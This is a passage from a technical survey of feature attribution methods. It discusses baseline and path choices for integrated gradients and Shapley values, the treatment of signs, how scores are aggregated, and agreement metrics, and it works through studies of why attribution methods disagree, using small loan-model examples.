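Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if each of an applicant's feature values is unique in the data, conditioning on any one of them leaves only that applicant. All features then get equal scores, regardless of the model. Averaging over applicants with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be.

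*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) frames the choice between interventional and conditional scores in the terms of its title. In its experiment on loans, changing the features that interventional scores ranked highest lowered applicants' predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional ranking did. This result is useful to an applicant who can change one feature at a time, but it is weak evidence about which scores are better in general, because interventional scores are designed to predict the effect of changing inputs and rerunning the model.

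Researchers have not agreed on whether to use conditional or interventional Shapley values. In the same month, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) called conditional values standard and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) called the interventional view dominant. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP, a fast version for decision trees, default to interventional values. Two tables of "SHAP values" for the same prediction may therefore be estimates of different quantities.

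### The path from the baseline to the input

IG requires one more choice, because there are many ways to travel from the baseline to the input. For a path γ(α) that starts at the baseline when α = 0 and ends at the input when α = 1, the score is

path score of feature i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (γ(α)) · γi′(α) dα

where γi′(α) is the rate at which feature i changes along the path. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(b), but the path decides how much each feature gets. In the loan example with baseline (0, 0), the two orders behind the Shapley values (salary first or loan first) are themselves paths, with scores (6, 0) and (8, −2), while the straight line gives (7, −1).

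Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with a symmetry argument. If swapping two features never changes a model's output, and the features have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they should get equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every model. For the model x1x2 at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the straight line gives each feature 0.5, while a path that raises x1 first gives all the credit to x2. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) provides other sets of axioms that single out the straight line.

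Averaging over several paths can preserve symmetry too. Shapley values with a fixed baseline average over all the paths that change one feature at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi connect them to IG by cutting each feature's change into many small steps and computing Shapley values with every step as a separate player. As the steps get smaller, nearly all the random orders stay close to the straight line, and for smooth functions each feature's total approaches its IG score. Without this subdivision, the two methods can differ. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Shapley gives (170, 46), while IG gives (180, 36), in proportion to the inputs.

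The symmetry argument does not depend on whether the inputs along the path are realistic. The straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through darker copies of the photograph, and the Shapley paths pass through copies with some pixels blacked out. Both kinds of image may be unlike the training data. Guided Integrated Gradients therefore adapts its path to the model's gradients, and another variant starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. As *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, other paths keep the main axioms of IG except possibly symmetry. Giving up symmetry for more realistic inputs divides the same total differently among the features.

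### Tests of baseline choice

In 2024, Koenen and Wright tested baselines on simulated data for which they knew each feature's true effect. In one simulation, the outcome was x1 + x2 + x3² + x4 plus noise, and x2 averaged 2. The scores for x2 averaged about 2 when the baseline was zero, but were centred on zero when the baseline was the mean. With the mean baseline, an observation with an average x2 therefore got a score close to zero for x2, even though x2 added about 2 to the outcome.

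Koenen and Wright then trained networks on 12 features, 200 times per setting, and correlated each feature's scores with its true effects across 1,000 test cases. IG with a zero baseline did worse when the data were not centred on zero, especially for more complex effects, and using the mean as the baseline largely fixed this. With centred data, most methods other than plain gradients gave similar correlations, and they concluded that methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines.

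The design of the test favours that conclusion. The true outcome was a sum of separate one-feature effects. For such a function, moving the baseline adds the same constant to a feature's score in every case, which doesn't change correlations. In the loan model, the features interact, so the change depends on the applicant. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 2) raises the loan's score by 4 − x1, which is 2 for our applicant and 1 for someone with a salary of €3,000. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they included no interactions and no correlated features, so the simulations also provide no evidence about the choice between interventional and conditional values. Even in this simple setting, methods with similar correlations differed in how well they separated relevant from irrelevant features, and those that averaged over many baselines did better than IG with the mean as its only baseline.

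Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with interacting variables that produce chaotic motion. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate reference scores for each family of methods without using the network. The methods fell into three groups: plain gradients, methods with a built-in baseline (gradient times input and LRP), and methods with a chosen baseline (IG and Shapley values). Scores from the first two groups were almost uncorrelated when their signs were included (−0.08 to 0.02). IG and Shapley values, both measured from the system's mean state, gave similar scores.

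Preprocessing can move a built-in baseline, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit did for gradient times input. Higgs and colleagues point out that the system never visits the all-zero state in its original coordinates. Standardising the data subtracts each variable's mean, so an all-zero input then represents the mean state.

On images, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three paths with three baselines on 500 ImageNet pictures. It used DiffID, a score based on inserting and deleting the top-ranked pixels, where higher is better:

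| Path | Black image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The three methods rank differently in every column. IG ranks last with two of the baselines and second with the blurred copy, where its score is almost twice its score with a black image. A claim that one path beats another is therefore incomplete without the baseline. Some of the gaps are small, and the test has its own baseline problem, since *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the value used to replace deleted pixels can determine which method ranks first.

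### Whether a neutral baseline exists

These choices would mostly disappear if every model had one neutral input. Sundararajan and colleagues think that most deep networks have a natural one, such as a black image for object recognition. They say the model's score on this input should be near zero and the input should carry no signal. A near-zero score isn't enough, because someone can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and that photograph still isn't neutral. For text, they replace each word's vector with zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

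Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare the baseline to the stationary road against which we measure a car's speed. Nobody has to mention the road, and they think the same is true of zero for pixels. But they concede that an object detector still returns boxes and class scores for a completely black image, so zero input is a clear convention that does not guarantee a neutral output.

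*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) instead defines neutrality by the model's behaviour. A neutral input lies on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. The paper's algorithm samples points on the boundary, then picks one for each input by a fixed criterion. This is probably the best case for neutrality, since it depends neither on what looks empty to a person nor on where a scale starts. The paper tests the method only on synthetic data.

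But the boundary usually contains many points. If refusing the loan has a logit of 0, as before, the boundary is the curve f = 0, which includes (0, 0), (0.5, 1) and (1, 3). At all three, the model gives approval a probability of exactly 50%. IG and Shapley values for our applicant are (7, −1) with the first as the baseline, (6, 0) with the second and (5, 1) with the third. The loan can count against the applicant, not at all or for the applicant, depending on how the analyst picks the neutral point. The analyst's criterion may also give different points for different applicants, which makes their scores harder to compare.

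Other objections concern the idea of absence. Ancona and colleagues point out that a baseline must itself be a possible input, so the model can't distinguish a missing feature from one that really has that value. With a black baseline, IG multiplies the average slope of every black pixel by zero. A model that recognises a black cat by its fur would get no credit for the blackest pixels. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that zero can also be arbitrary. If a dataset codes men as 1 and women as 0, gender scores zero for every woman under an all-zero baseline, and reversing the code makes it score zero for every man. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a further problem, in which blanking out some features makes models misclassify inputs that still contain the relevant ones. (Researchers who ablate parts of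 a circuit face the same choice between zero, an average and a value from another input.)

Averaging over a reference distribution removes the dependence on a single point, but someone still has to choose the distribution. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several such methods and describes them as mitigating the dependence on a baseline. Comparing a refused applicant with all past applicants answers a different question from comparing that applicant with approved ones, and neither group is neutral. The objections to a neutral baseline are therefore stronger than the case for one, at least if "neutral" means that the model alone determines it. A bank can still make it a rule to use one reference group for every applicant and method. Its IG scores and Shapley values would then add up to the same total, although they could still divide it differently among the features.

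## Signs, aggregation and agreement scores

Attribution methods return signed numbers, sometimes hundreds for a single word. Most comparisons between methods use rankings, so researchers first have to decide how to treat negative numbers, how to combine multiple numbers for a word into one, and how many top features to keep. Each decision can change which methods appear to agree.

### What a minus sign means

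A negative gradient means that raising the feature would lower the output. A negative IG or Shapley score means that the feature's change from its baseline value lowered the output. A feature's gradient and score can therefore have opposite signs. In the loan example with a baseline of two loans, the slope with respect to the number of loans averaged −1, but the feature's score was +1 because the applicant had fewer loans than the baseline.

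The sign also depends on which output the analyst explains. If a model outputs probabilities for approving and refusing a loan, the two sum to one, so a feature's IG or Shapley score for refusal is its score for approval with the sign reversed. The sign can also differ between a class's logit and its probability. Suppose a word lowers a news classifier's logit for "sport" by 1 and its logits for all other topics by 3. The word gets a negative score for the "sport" logit, although it raises the probability of "sport".

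When a model predicts a quantity, such as a house price, a negative score means that the feature lowered the prediction, not that it was evidence against a class. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, therefore ranks features by absolute value in such tasks, on the grounds that contributions of either sign can bring the prediction to its final value.

*A matter of attitude* (2023) explains that lowering the value of a pixel with a negative gradient would raise the class's score. A dark ball on a light floor may therefore get negative gradients where a light ball on a dark floor gets positive ones, even if the model relies on the ball in both pictures. This may be why researchers often keep the signs for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in uniform colours, but usually take absolute values for the photographs in ImageNet. According to *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024), some methods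 discard negative gradients on the assumption that they are not evidence for the class, while others treat them as evidence for it.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tries three treatments of negative scores. For the loan applicant in the first section, with +0.8 for salary, −0.5 for debt and −1.1 for past bankruptcy, they give three different rankings:

| Treatment | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Keep the signs | salary, debt, bankruptcy |
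| Set negative scores to zero | salary, then debt and bankruptcy tied |
| Take absolute values | bankruptcy, salary, debt |

Signed values show what helped the applicant most, while absolute values show what moved the score most in either direction. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* chose a treatment of the values separately for each method, picking the one that did best on one test of relevance. For IG, this was the absolute value. This lets each method do as well as it can on that test, but the results apply to each method only with its chosen treatment, and they may not hold for someone who uses IG with its signs.

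Taking absolute values hides whether a feature counted for or against the output. For this reason, Ancona and colleagues excluded ordinary saliency maps, which show the absolute value of each gradient, from their comparison. Absolute values also break completeness. The applicant's IG scores of 7 and −1 sum to the change in output, 6, but their absolute values sum to 8.

Squaring the scores gives the same order as taking absolute values but exaggerates the differences. Bankruptcy makes up 46% of the sum of the three absolute values above and 58% of the sum of their squares. Some tests square the scores before removing features and retraining the model. An analyst who wants to keep the signs can draw separate maps for positive and negative gradients, as *A matter of attitude* does.

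Some scores can't be negative, including attention weights and the final heatmaps of Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero. Comparing their signs with those of SHAP values is meaningless, though we can still compare rankings.

### Combining the numbers for one word

A language model represents each word as an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and gradient methods give each of those numbers its own score. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out that the individual dimensions have no interpretation, so researchers combine their scores into one score per word. They usually take the sum, the mean or the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). The choice can reverse the order of two words:

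| Rule | Word A: (3, −3, 0.5) | Word B: (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Sum of absolute values | 6.5 | 2 |
| Euclidean length | 4.27 | 1.41 |

Word B ranks first by sum or mean because word A's large scores nearly cancel. The other two rules don't allow cancellation, so they rank word A first. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that these two rules also produce no negative scores, so choosing either one removes the sign.

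One way to choose between the rules is to ask which results depend on the axes of the embedding. In a network that begins by multiplying each embedding by a matrix, we can rotate the axes and adjust the matrix so that every output stays the same. A sensible score for a word should stay the same too. Take a word with the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (3, −3), and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

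| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Gradient | (3, −3) | (0, −4.24) |
| Sum of the gradient | 0 | −4.24 |
| Length of the gradient | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Sum of gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Length of gradient times input | 4.24 | 0 |

By this criterion, we should use the length for plain gradients and the sum for gradient times input. We should also sum IG's scores, because IG behaves like gradient times input and summing preserves completeness, so a word's total is its share of the change in output.

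The best-known experiment on this choice supports the opposite conclusion. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) used multilingual models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that a faithful method should give similar explanations for sentences with the same meaning. They ran each attribution method on an English sentence pair and its translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, matched the words across languages, and correlated the rankings. Gradient times input scored 0.06 when they averaged over dimensions and 0.72 when they took the length, which moved it from sixth of eight methods to first. IG improved from 0.19 to 0.61. Saliency stayed at 0.57 because it had already taken absolute values.

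But consistency across translations is weak evidence of faithfulness. Layer activation, one of the eight methods, uses a layer's activations but not their effect on the prediction, yet it came second, with 0.70, when Zaman and Belinkov used lengths. A word's score can therefore be very stable across languages without reflecting why the model chose its answer. Lengths may do well on this test partly because positive and negative values can't cancel in them, which makes them less noisy.

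Zaman and Belinkov also compared the scores with words that people had highlighted as reasons. Using lengths raised the result for gradient times input from 0.40 to 0.65 on this measure. But when they deleted the top words and measured the fall in the model's confidence, the choice of rule hardly mattered (0.29 and 0.31). So we can't say that one rule is better in general, and a published result for "gradient times input" on text is incomplete unless it states the rule used.

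### Combining scores over a dataset

Similar problems arise when an analyst summarises thousands of explanations. If a feature scores +5 on half the cases and −5 on the rest, its mean score is 0 and its mean absolute score is 5. If another feature scores +1 on every case, both means are 1. The analyst's choice of mean therefore determines whether the first feature appears irrelevant or five times as important as the second.

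The mean score is especially uninformative when the baseline is the average case. In a linear model, each feature's IG or Shapley score is then its coefficient times its distance from the feature's mean. These distances average to zero, so every feature's mean score is zero, however much the model uses it. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but it gives the same result for a feature that always adds 5 and one that adds 5 half the time and subtracts 5 otherwise.

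Squaring scores before averaging them gives extra weight to rare, large effects. If a feature scores +100 on 1% of cases and 0 on the others, its mean and its mean absolute score are both 1, the same as for a feature that always scores +1. But the square root of its mean squared score is 10, compared with 1 for the constant feature. An auditor looking for rare but serious problems might prefer this rule, while someone describing a typical decision probably would not.

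Two methods can also give the same average scores across a dataset while disagreeing about every case in it. Suppose method A gives two features the scores (5, 1) for one applicant and (1, 4) for another, while method B gives them (1, 4) for the first applicant and (5, 1) for the second. Both methods' scores average (3, 2.5), but the methods rank different features highest for both applicants. Researchers can detect this disagreement by calculating agreement for each case before averaging, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) does for methods that score training documents instead of input features.

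### Six agreement scores

Krishna and colleagues turned what data scientists told them in interviews into six agreement scores. Since nearly all the interviewees rejected direct comparison of values, the scores use the size of a value only to rank features. Let Ta and Tb be the sets of k features with the largest absolute values in explanations a and b. The first four scores are

feature agreement = (number of features in both Ta and Tb) / k

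rank agreement = (number of features in both, with the same rank) / k

sign agreement = (number of features in both, with the same sign) / k

signed rank agreement = (number of features in both, with the same rank and sign) / k

The other two apply to any n features that the user selects, which may be all of them:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 · Σ (difference in rank)² / [n(n² − 1)]

pairwise rank agreement = (number of pairs in the same order) / [n(n − 1)/2]

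The rank correlation is Spearman's, using the formula for rankings with no tied features. It ranges from −1 to 1, while the other scores range from 0 to 1.

Here are two invented explanations of one loan decision, with ranks by absolute value in brackets:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | +8 (1) | +0.5 (2) |
| Debt | −5 (2) | −0.6 (1) |
| Savings | +4 (3) | −0.4 (3) |
| Years in job | +3 (4) | +0.1 (6) |
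| Age | −2 (5) | −0.2 (5) |
| Postcode | +1 (6) | +0.3 (4) |

The first four scores use k = 3, and the other two use all six features. The results range from no agreement to perfect agreement. The third column is a random control, which shows the average result for two explanations with random rankings and signs.

| Agreement score | A and B | Random | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | 0.50 | signs and the order of the top three |
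| Sign agreement | 0.67 | 0.25 | the order of the top three |
| Rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.17 | signs and how far apart two ranks are |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.08 | how far apart two ranks are |
| Rank correlation | 0.71 | 0 | signs |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.73 | 0.50 | signs and how far apart two ranks are |

The first four scores also ignore all features ranked below the top k. The last two count a swap between the fifth and sixth features as much as a swap between the first and second.

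Rank agreement can be low even when two methods rank features similarly. If method B puts one new feature at the top and otherwise keeps A's order, every shared feature moves down one place. With k = 5, feature agreement is then 0.8 and rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version, which gives each shared feature partial credit of 1 − (difference in rank)/k and yields 0.64 here.

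Other researchers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared top features by the number that appear in either top set. Two sets of 20 that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33, instead of the 0.5 they would get from dividing by the set size. Researchers also use the index to compare circuits. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applies it to the top 20 tokens from each of five methods, chosen by absolute value, and uses the signs only for display. Two methods could therefore get a perfect score even if they disagreed on whether each of those tokens was evidence for or against a diagnosis.

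Rank-biased overlap compares the top feature in two rankings, then the top two, the top three and so on, giving each further step less weight. This suits users who care mostly about the first few features, but they must choose how quickly the weights shrink.

If both explanations measure the same target quantity, we can also subtract one from the other. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this for repeated SHAP runs on the same case and takes the Euclidean length of the difference. It warns that a small distance can hide a change in the top features. For instance, (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are only 0.03 apart, but the top feature is different. This change may be harmless for an engineer checking whether the estimates are stable, but it matters to a lender that must state its main reason for refusing a loan.

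### How k and ties change the result

The larger k is relative to the number of features, the more two explanations must overlap. If each selects five of seven features, they share at least three, so feature agreement can't be below 0.6. The average feature agreement between two random rankings is k divided by the number of features, which is 5/7, or about 0.71, in this example. When k includes every feature, feature agreement is always 1.

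Results with different values of k or different numbers of features are therefore hard to compare directly. One remedy is to calculate how much of the distance between the random control and perfect agreement a pair of methods covers. A feature agreement of 0.8 with five of seven features covers 30% of that distance. A feature agreement of 0.61 with 11 words of 44, where random rankings average 0.25, covers 48%, so it is the stronger result despite the lower score.

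Ties are common because many explanations contain zeros. LIME's penalty can remove features, Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and IG gives zero to any feature that equals its baseline. Suppose there are ten features, and method A gives nonzero scores only to features 1, 2 and 3, while method B gives them only to features 4, 5 and 6. If k = 5 and the software breaks ties by column order, A's top five are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and B's are 4, 5, 6, 1 and 2. Feature agreement is then 0.8, even though the methods share no features with nonzero scores. Limiting the top set to features with nonzero scores would prevent this, though the two sets might then have different sizes.

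Ties also affect pairwise rank agreement. Krishna and colleagues' formula assigns a pair 1 if the first feature is more important than the second and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as 0. If one method gives three features scores of (3, 2, 1) and another gives them (1, 0, 0), the methods agree on two of the three pairs when we list the features in this order, and on all three when we list them in reverse.

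Kendall's tau, another common rank correlation, has a version that corrects for ties. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. The corrected version, tau-b, replaces the divisor:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(N − ta)(N − tb)]

Here C and D are the numbers of pairs in the same and opposite orders, N is the total number of pairs, and ta and tb are the numbers of tied pairs in each explanation. For the scores above, tau-b is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82, in whatever order we list the features. *MCIR* (2026) uses tau-b for complete rankings and reports the Jaccard distance between top sets separately. This is sensible because the two measures can diverge.

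### How much the methods disagree

In the 2024 journal version of their study, Krishna and colleagues compare six attribution methods on six models and four datasets. The methods are LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, IG and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They call a disagreement non-trivial if rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other five scores is below 0.75.

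The COMPAS dataset has seven features about criminal defendants, and the models predict a risk score for reoffending. For a neural network on this dataset, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders. Feature agreement with k = 5 was somewhat higher than most other scores, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because random rankings would average 0.71. The threshold of 0.75 is therefore barely above chance.

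The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with IG, but agreement between the two groups was weaker. This is expected from the formulas, because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while gradient times input and IG measure contributions and can give identical results in some networks.

Disagreement was greater on AG News, where a recurrent network sorts news articles by topic. Krishna and colleagues used the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, though two random rankings of 44 words would average only 0.02. Feature agreement between the gradient and gradient times input was 0.61, well above the 0.25 expected by chance.

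On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the image, agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. IG and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend heavily on how finely an explanation divides the image. The comparison can't establish this because the methods differ too. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the effects of switching segments on and off, while IG and SmoothGrad measure different quantities from each other.

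### How users choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, what they would do about such conflicts. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs of explanations for predictions on COMPAS. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs with high disagreement, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often methods disagree in practice.

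When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the explanations or answer "it depends", which they did in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input only 7%. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent its paper was, 32% were about one explanation matching their intuition better, and 23% were about LIME and SHAP being suited to tabular data.

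Few of these reasons concern what the person wanted to know. Someone asking how a small change in a defendant's record would affect the prediction should use the gradient, however old its paper is. Relying on intuition is also risky because, if a model uses something it shouldn't, the accurate explanation may be the one that looks wrong.

Of the 19 participants who also described their own work, 14 had encountered disagreements in it. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or good documentation. Five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

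### Agreement as evidence of quality

Some researchers judge a new method by how well it agrees with established ones. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, call this "agreement as evaluation" and trace it to a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, who argued that attention weights are not explanations, because they correlate poorly with gradient times input and with the effect of leaving out each word. Later papers cited higher correlations as evidence of improved attention. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) used a similar test to question whether concentrating attention on fewer words makes it easier to interpret. Its reference score was the length of each word's gradient, so its result also depends on a rule for combining dimensions.

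Neely and colleagues checked whether the established methods agree. They ran LIME, IG, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP on a recurrent network and DistilBERT, a small transformer, using five text datasets. The SHAP approximations were Grad-SHAP, which builds on IG, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. They measured agreement by the average Kendall's tau over all words.

Some methods agreed well on the recurrent network. IG and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. On DistilBERT, the same two methods had a tau of 0.05 on that dataset. The only moderate correlations on DistilBERT were between methods that share most of their calculation, such as IG and Grad-SHAP (0.39 to 0.55). Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are meant to approximate the same quantity, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.18.

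How good a new method looks depends on which of these references the researcher picks. If Grad-SHAP were new, it would score 0.50 on SST-2 with IG as the reference and 0.04 with Deep-SHAP. Attention would sometimes score higher than the methods meant to replace it. On all five datasets, DistilBERT's attention weights, combined across layers, agreed more closely with DeepLIFT than IG did, but few people would conclude from this that attention explains the model better than IG does.

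Some of the low correlations come from the agreement score. Neely and colleagues show six explanations of the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial". The heatmaps highlight roughly the same words, but the average Kendall's tau is 0.01. Tau weights every pair of words equally, and most words in a sentence have small scores whose order may be mostly noise. If two methods agree on the top two of 20 words, in the same order, and rank the other 18 at random, tau averages 0.19.

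Jain and Wallace suggested comparing only the top k words for this reason. Neely and colleagues reply that k is hard to choose systematically across models, tasks and datasets. They also doubt that there is one ideal ranking that every method should recover. For example, if two words together create a contradiction between sentences, it is unclear which should rank higher.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* tests how closely two methods are related differently, by training a classifier to predict which of two documents one method ranks higher from the difference between the documents' scores under the other method. If one method always reversed the other's ranking, their rank correlation would be −1, but the classifier could learn the reversal and predict every pair correctly. Success shows that one method's scores contain information about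 the other's ranking, but not that either method is right about the model.

Agreement with an established method is good evidence when the new method is meant to estimate a quantity that the established one calculates exactly. With ten features, for example, a computer can calculate exact Shapley values, and a sampled version of KernelSHAP that uses the same value function should match them. Any gap is an error in the estimate. Attention weights and IG have different target quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

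Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, rather than using agreement between methods as an evaluation. A model may not reason as people expect, so this approach has the same weakness as the choices made by participants in Krishna and colleagues' study. In Zaman and Belinkov's experiments, the methods that best matched human highlights were not the most consistent across translations.

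## Whether disagreement shows that a method is wrong

Attribution methods often disagree, but this shows that at least one is wrong only if they measure the same quantity. If two thermometers in the same room show 20 °C and 23 °C, at least one of them is wrong, whereas a temperature of 20 °C doesn't conflict with a humidity of 45%. The loan's gradient of 0 and IG score of −1 in the first worked example don't conflict either, because they measure different quantities.

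### A principle and a protocol

Sarpong and Commey turn this idea into a principle. They hold that a disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution (the rule for choosing which altered inputs to try). Otherwise, they write, it "reflects the choices, not the model". They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

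1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by rerunning it with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything so far matches.

Suppose two analysts explain the same decision by the variant of the loan model with a squared term, 3x1 − 2x2 + x1x2², for the applicant at (2, 1). Analyst A runs IG on the logit with the baseline (0, 0) and approximates the integral with five steps. Analyst B runs KernelSHAP on the probability with the baseline (0, 2). Their scores for salary and the loan change as they follow the protocol:

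| Stage | A: IG | B: KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| First reports | 6.88, −0.24 | 0.930, 0.049 |
| Both explain the logit | 6.88, −0.24 | 11, −1 |
| Both use the baseline (0, 0) | 6.88, −0.24 | 7, −1 |
| Approximation error removed | 6.67, −0.67 | 7, −1 |

At first, the loan counts against the applicant in A's report and in their favour in B's. This conflict disappears once both explain the logit. The third step corrects an error in A's scores, which summed to 6.64 when the output had risen by exactly 6.

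Under the fourth step, the analysts would report the remaining gap of 0.33 per feature as a substantive disagreement. But neither method is wrong, because IG and Shapley values use different paths. The protocol has no step for comparing paths or perturbation distributions, although the principle mentions both, and adding one would fix this.

The principle is too strong in one respect, because a gap between two methods that make different choices can reveal something about the model to a person who knows their formulas. In a linear model with a zero baseline, gradient times input, occlusion, IG and Shapley values all give each feature its coefficient times its value, so any gap between them shows that the model isn't linear. The analysts' gap of 0.33 also shows that their model isn't a sum of smooth one-feature functions and plain products, since the scores would then have been equal by Feng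 and colleagues' theorem. If two methods share every choice, they compute the same quantity, and any difference between them comes from approximation error or a bug, which reflects the software instead of the model.

### Fitting a simple function near an input

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain such gaps by treating eight attribution methods as versions of one procedure. Each method fits a linear function to the model over a neighbourhood, meaning a set of altered inputs, and reports the coefficients. The methods differ in how they alter the input and how they measure the error of the fit:

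| How the input is altered | What the fit matches | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Add random noise to every feature | outputs | C-LIME (a LIME variant for continuous features) |
| Add random noise to every feature | slopes | SmoothGrad; the gradient, as the noise shrinks to zero |
| Multiply the whole input by one random number | slopes | IG (numbers from 0 to 1); gradient times input (numbers close to 1) |
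| Switch features on and off | outputs | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion |

IG can be described as a fitting method, although its formula contains no fitting. It multiplies the input by a mean slope, and the mean of a set of slopes is the single number with the smallest average squared distance from them. This description does not apply to DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM.

On this view, two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they approximate the same model over different ranges of input. For the model x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2, which is the slope at that point. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1, which is the average slope between 0 and 1.

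Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the maximum error of the best simple function over all inputs. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another. For x² between 0 and 2, the best line is 2x − 0.5, which has a maximum error of 0.5, so every line is off by at least 0.5 somewhere. The tangent at 1, 2x − 1, is nearly perfect close to 1 but off by 1 at 0 and at 2.

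This rules out a method that is best everywhere, but not much else. The second neighbourhood can be a single distant point, chosen after seeing the explanation, that may not matter to anyone. Once a user has specified a neighbourhood, the theorem does not rule out a best explanation, which is the one fitted there. If the model is linear, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

The same dependence affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues took a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features and altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method ranks features well, altering its lowest-ranked ones should barely change the prediction. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, IG and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best on the test that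 altered inputs in roughly the way its own methods do.

### Choosing a method by its axioms

Perhaps we can settle disagreements by asking which method has the right properties. Han and colleagues suggest one such property, model recovery, which requires the explanation of a linear model to return the model's coefficients. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the coefficients. The other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, so Han and colleagues advise against using them on such data, except for IG and gradient times input when the multiplication is dropped.

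Judging methods by model recovery assumes that the user wants the model's coefficients. In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, this criterion favours the gradient, which helps someone decide where to put an extra dollar but doesn't show where most of the predicted capital comes from.

Completeness has the opposite bias. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but is nearly flat by the end. IG attributes all of this increase to x, while the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. They present the small gradient as a failure that integration repairs. It is a failure for explaining what produced the output, but it is the better answer to whether increasing x further would help.

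Axioms can also fail to single out one method. In Sarpong and Commey's table of nine axioms, exact Shapley values and IG satisfy the same six without conditions, including completeness, symmetry and linearity. Shapley values also satisfy consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of features. IG has a better claim to continuity, which requires that small changes in the input not cause scores to jump. Choosing between the two methods means deciding which of these properties matters more, and adding another axiom cannot make that decision neutral.

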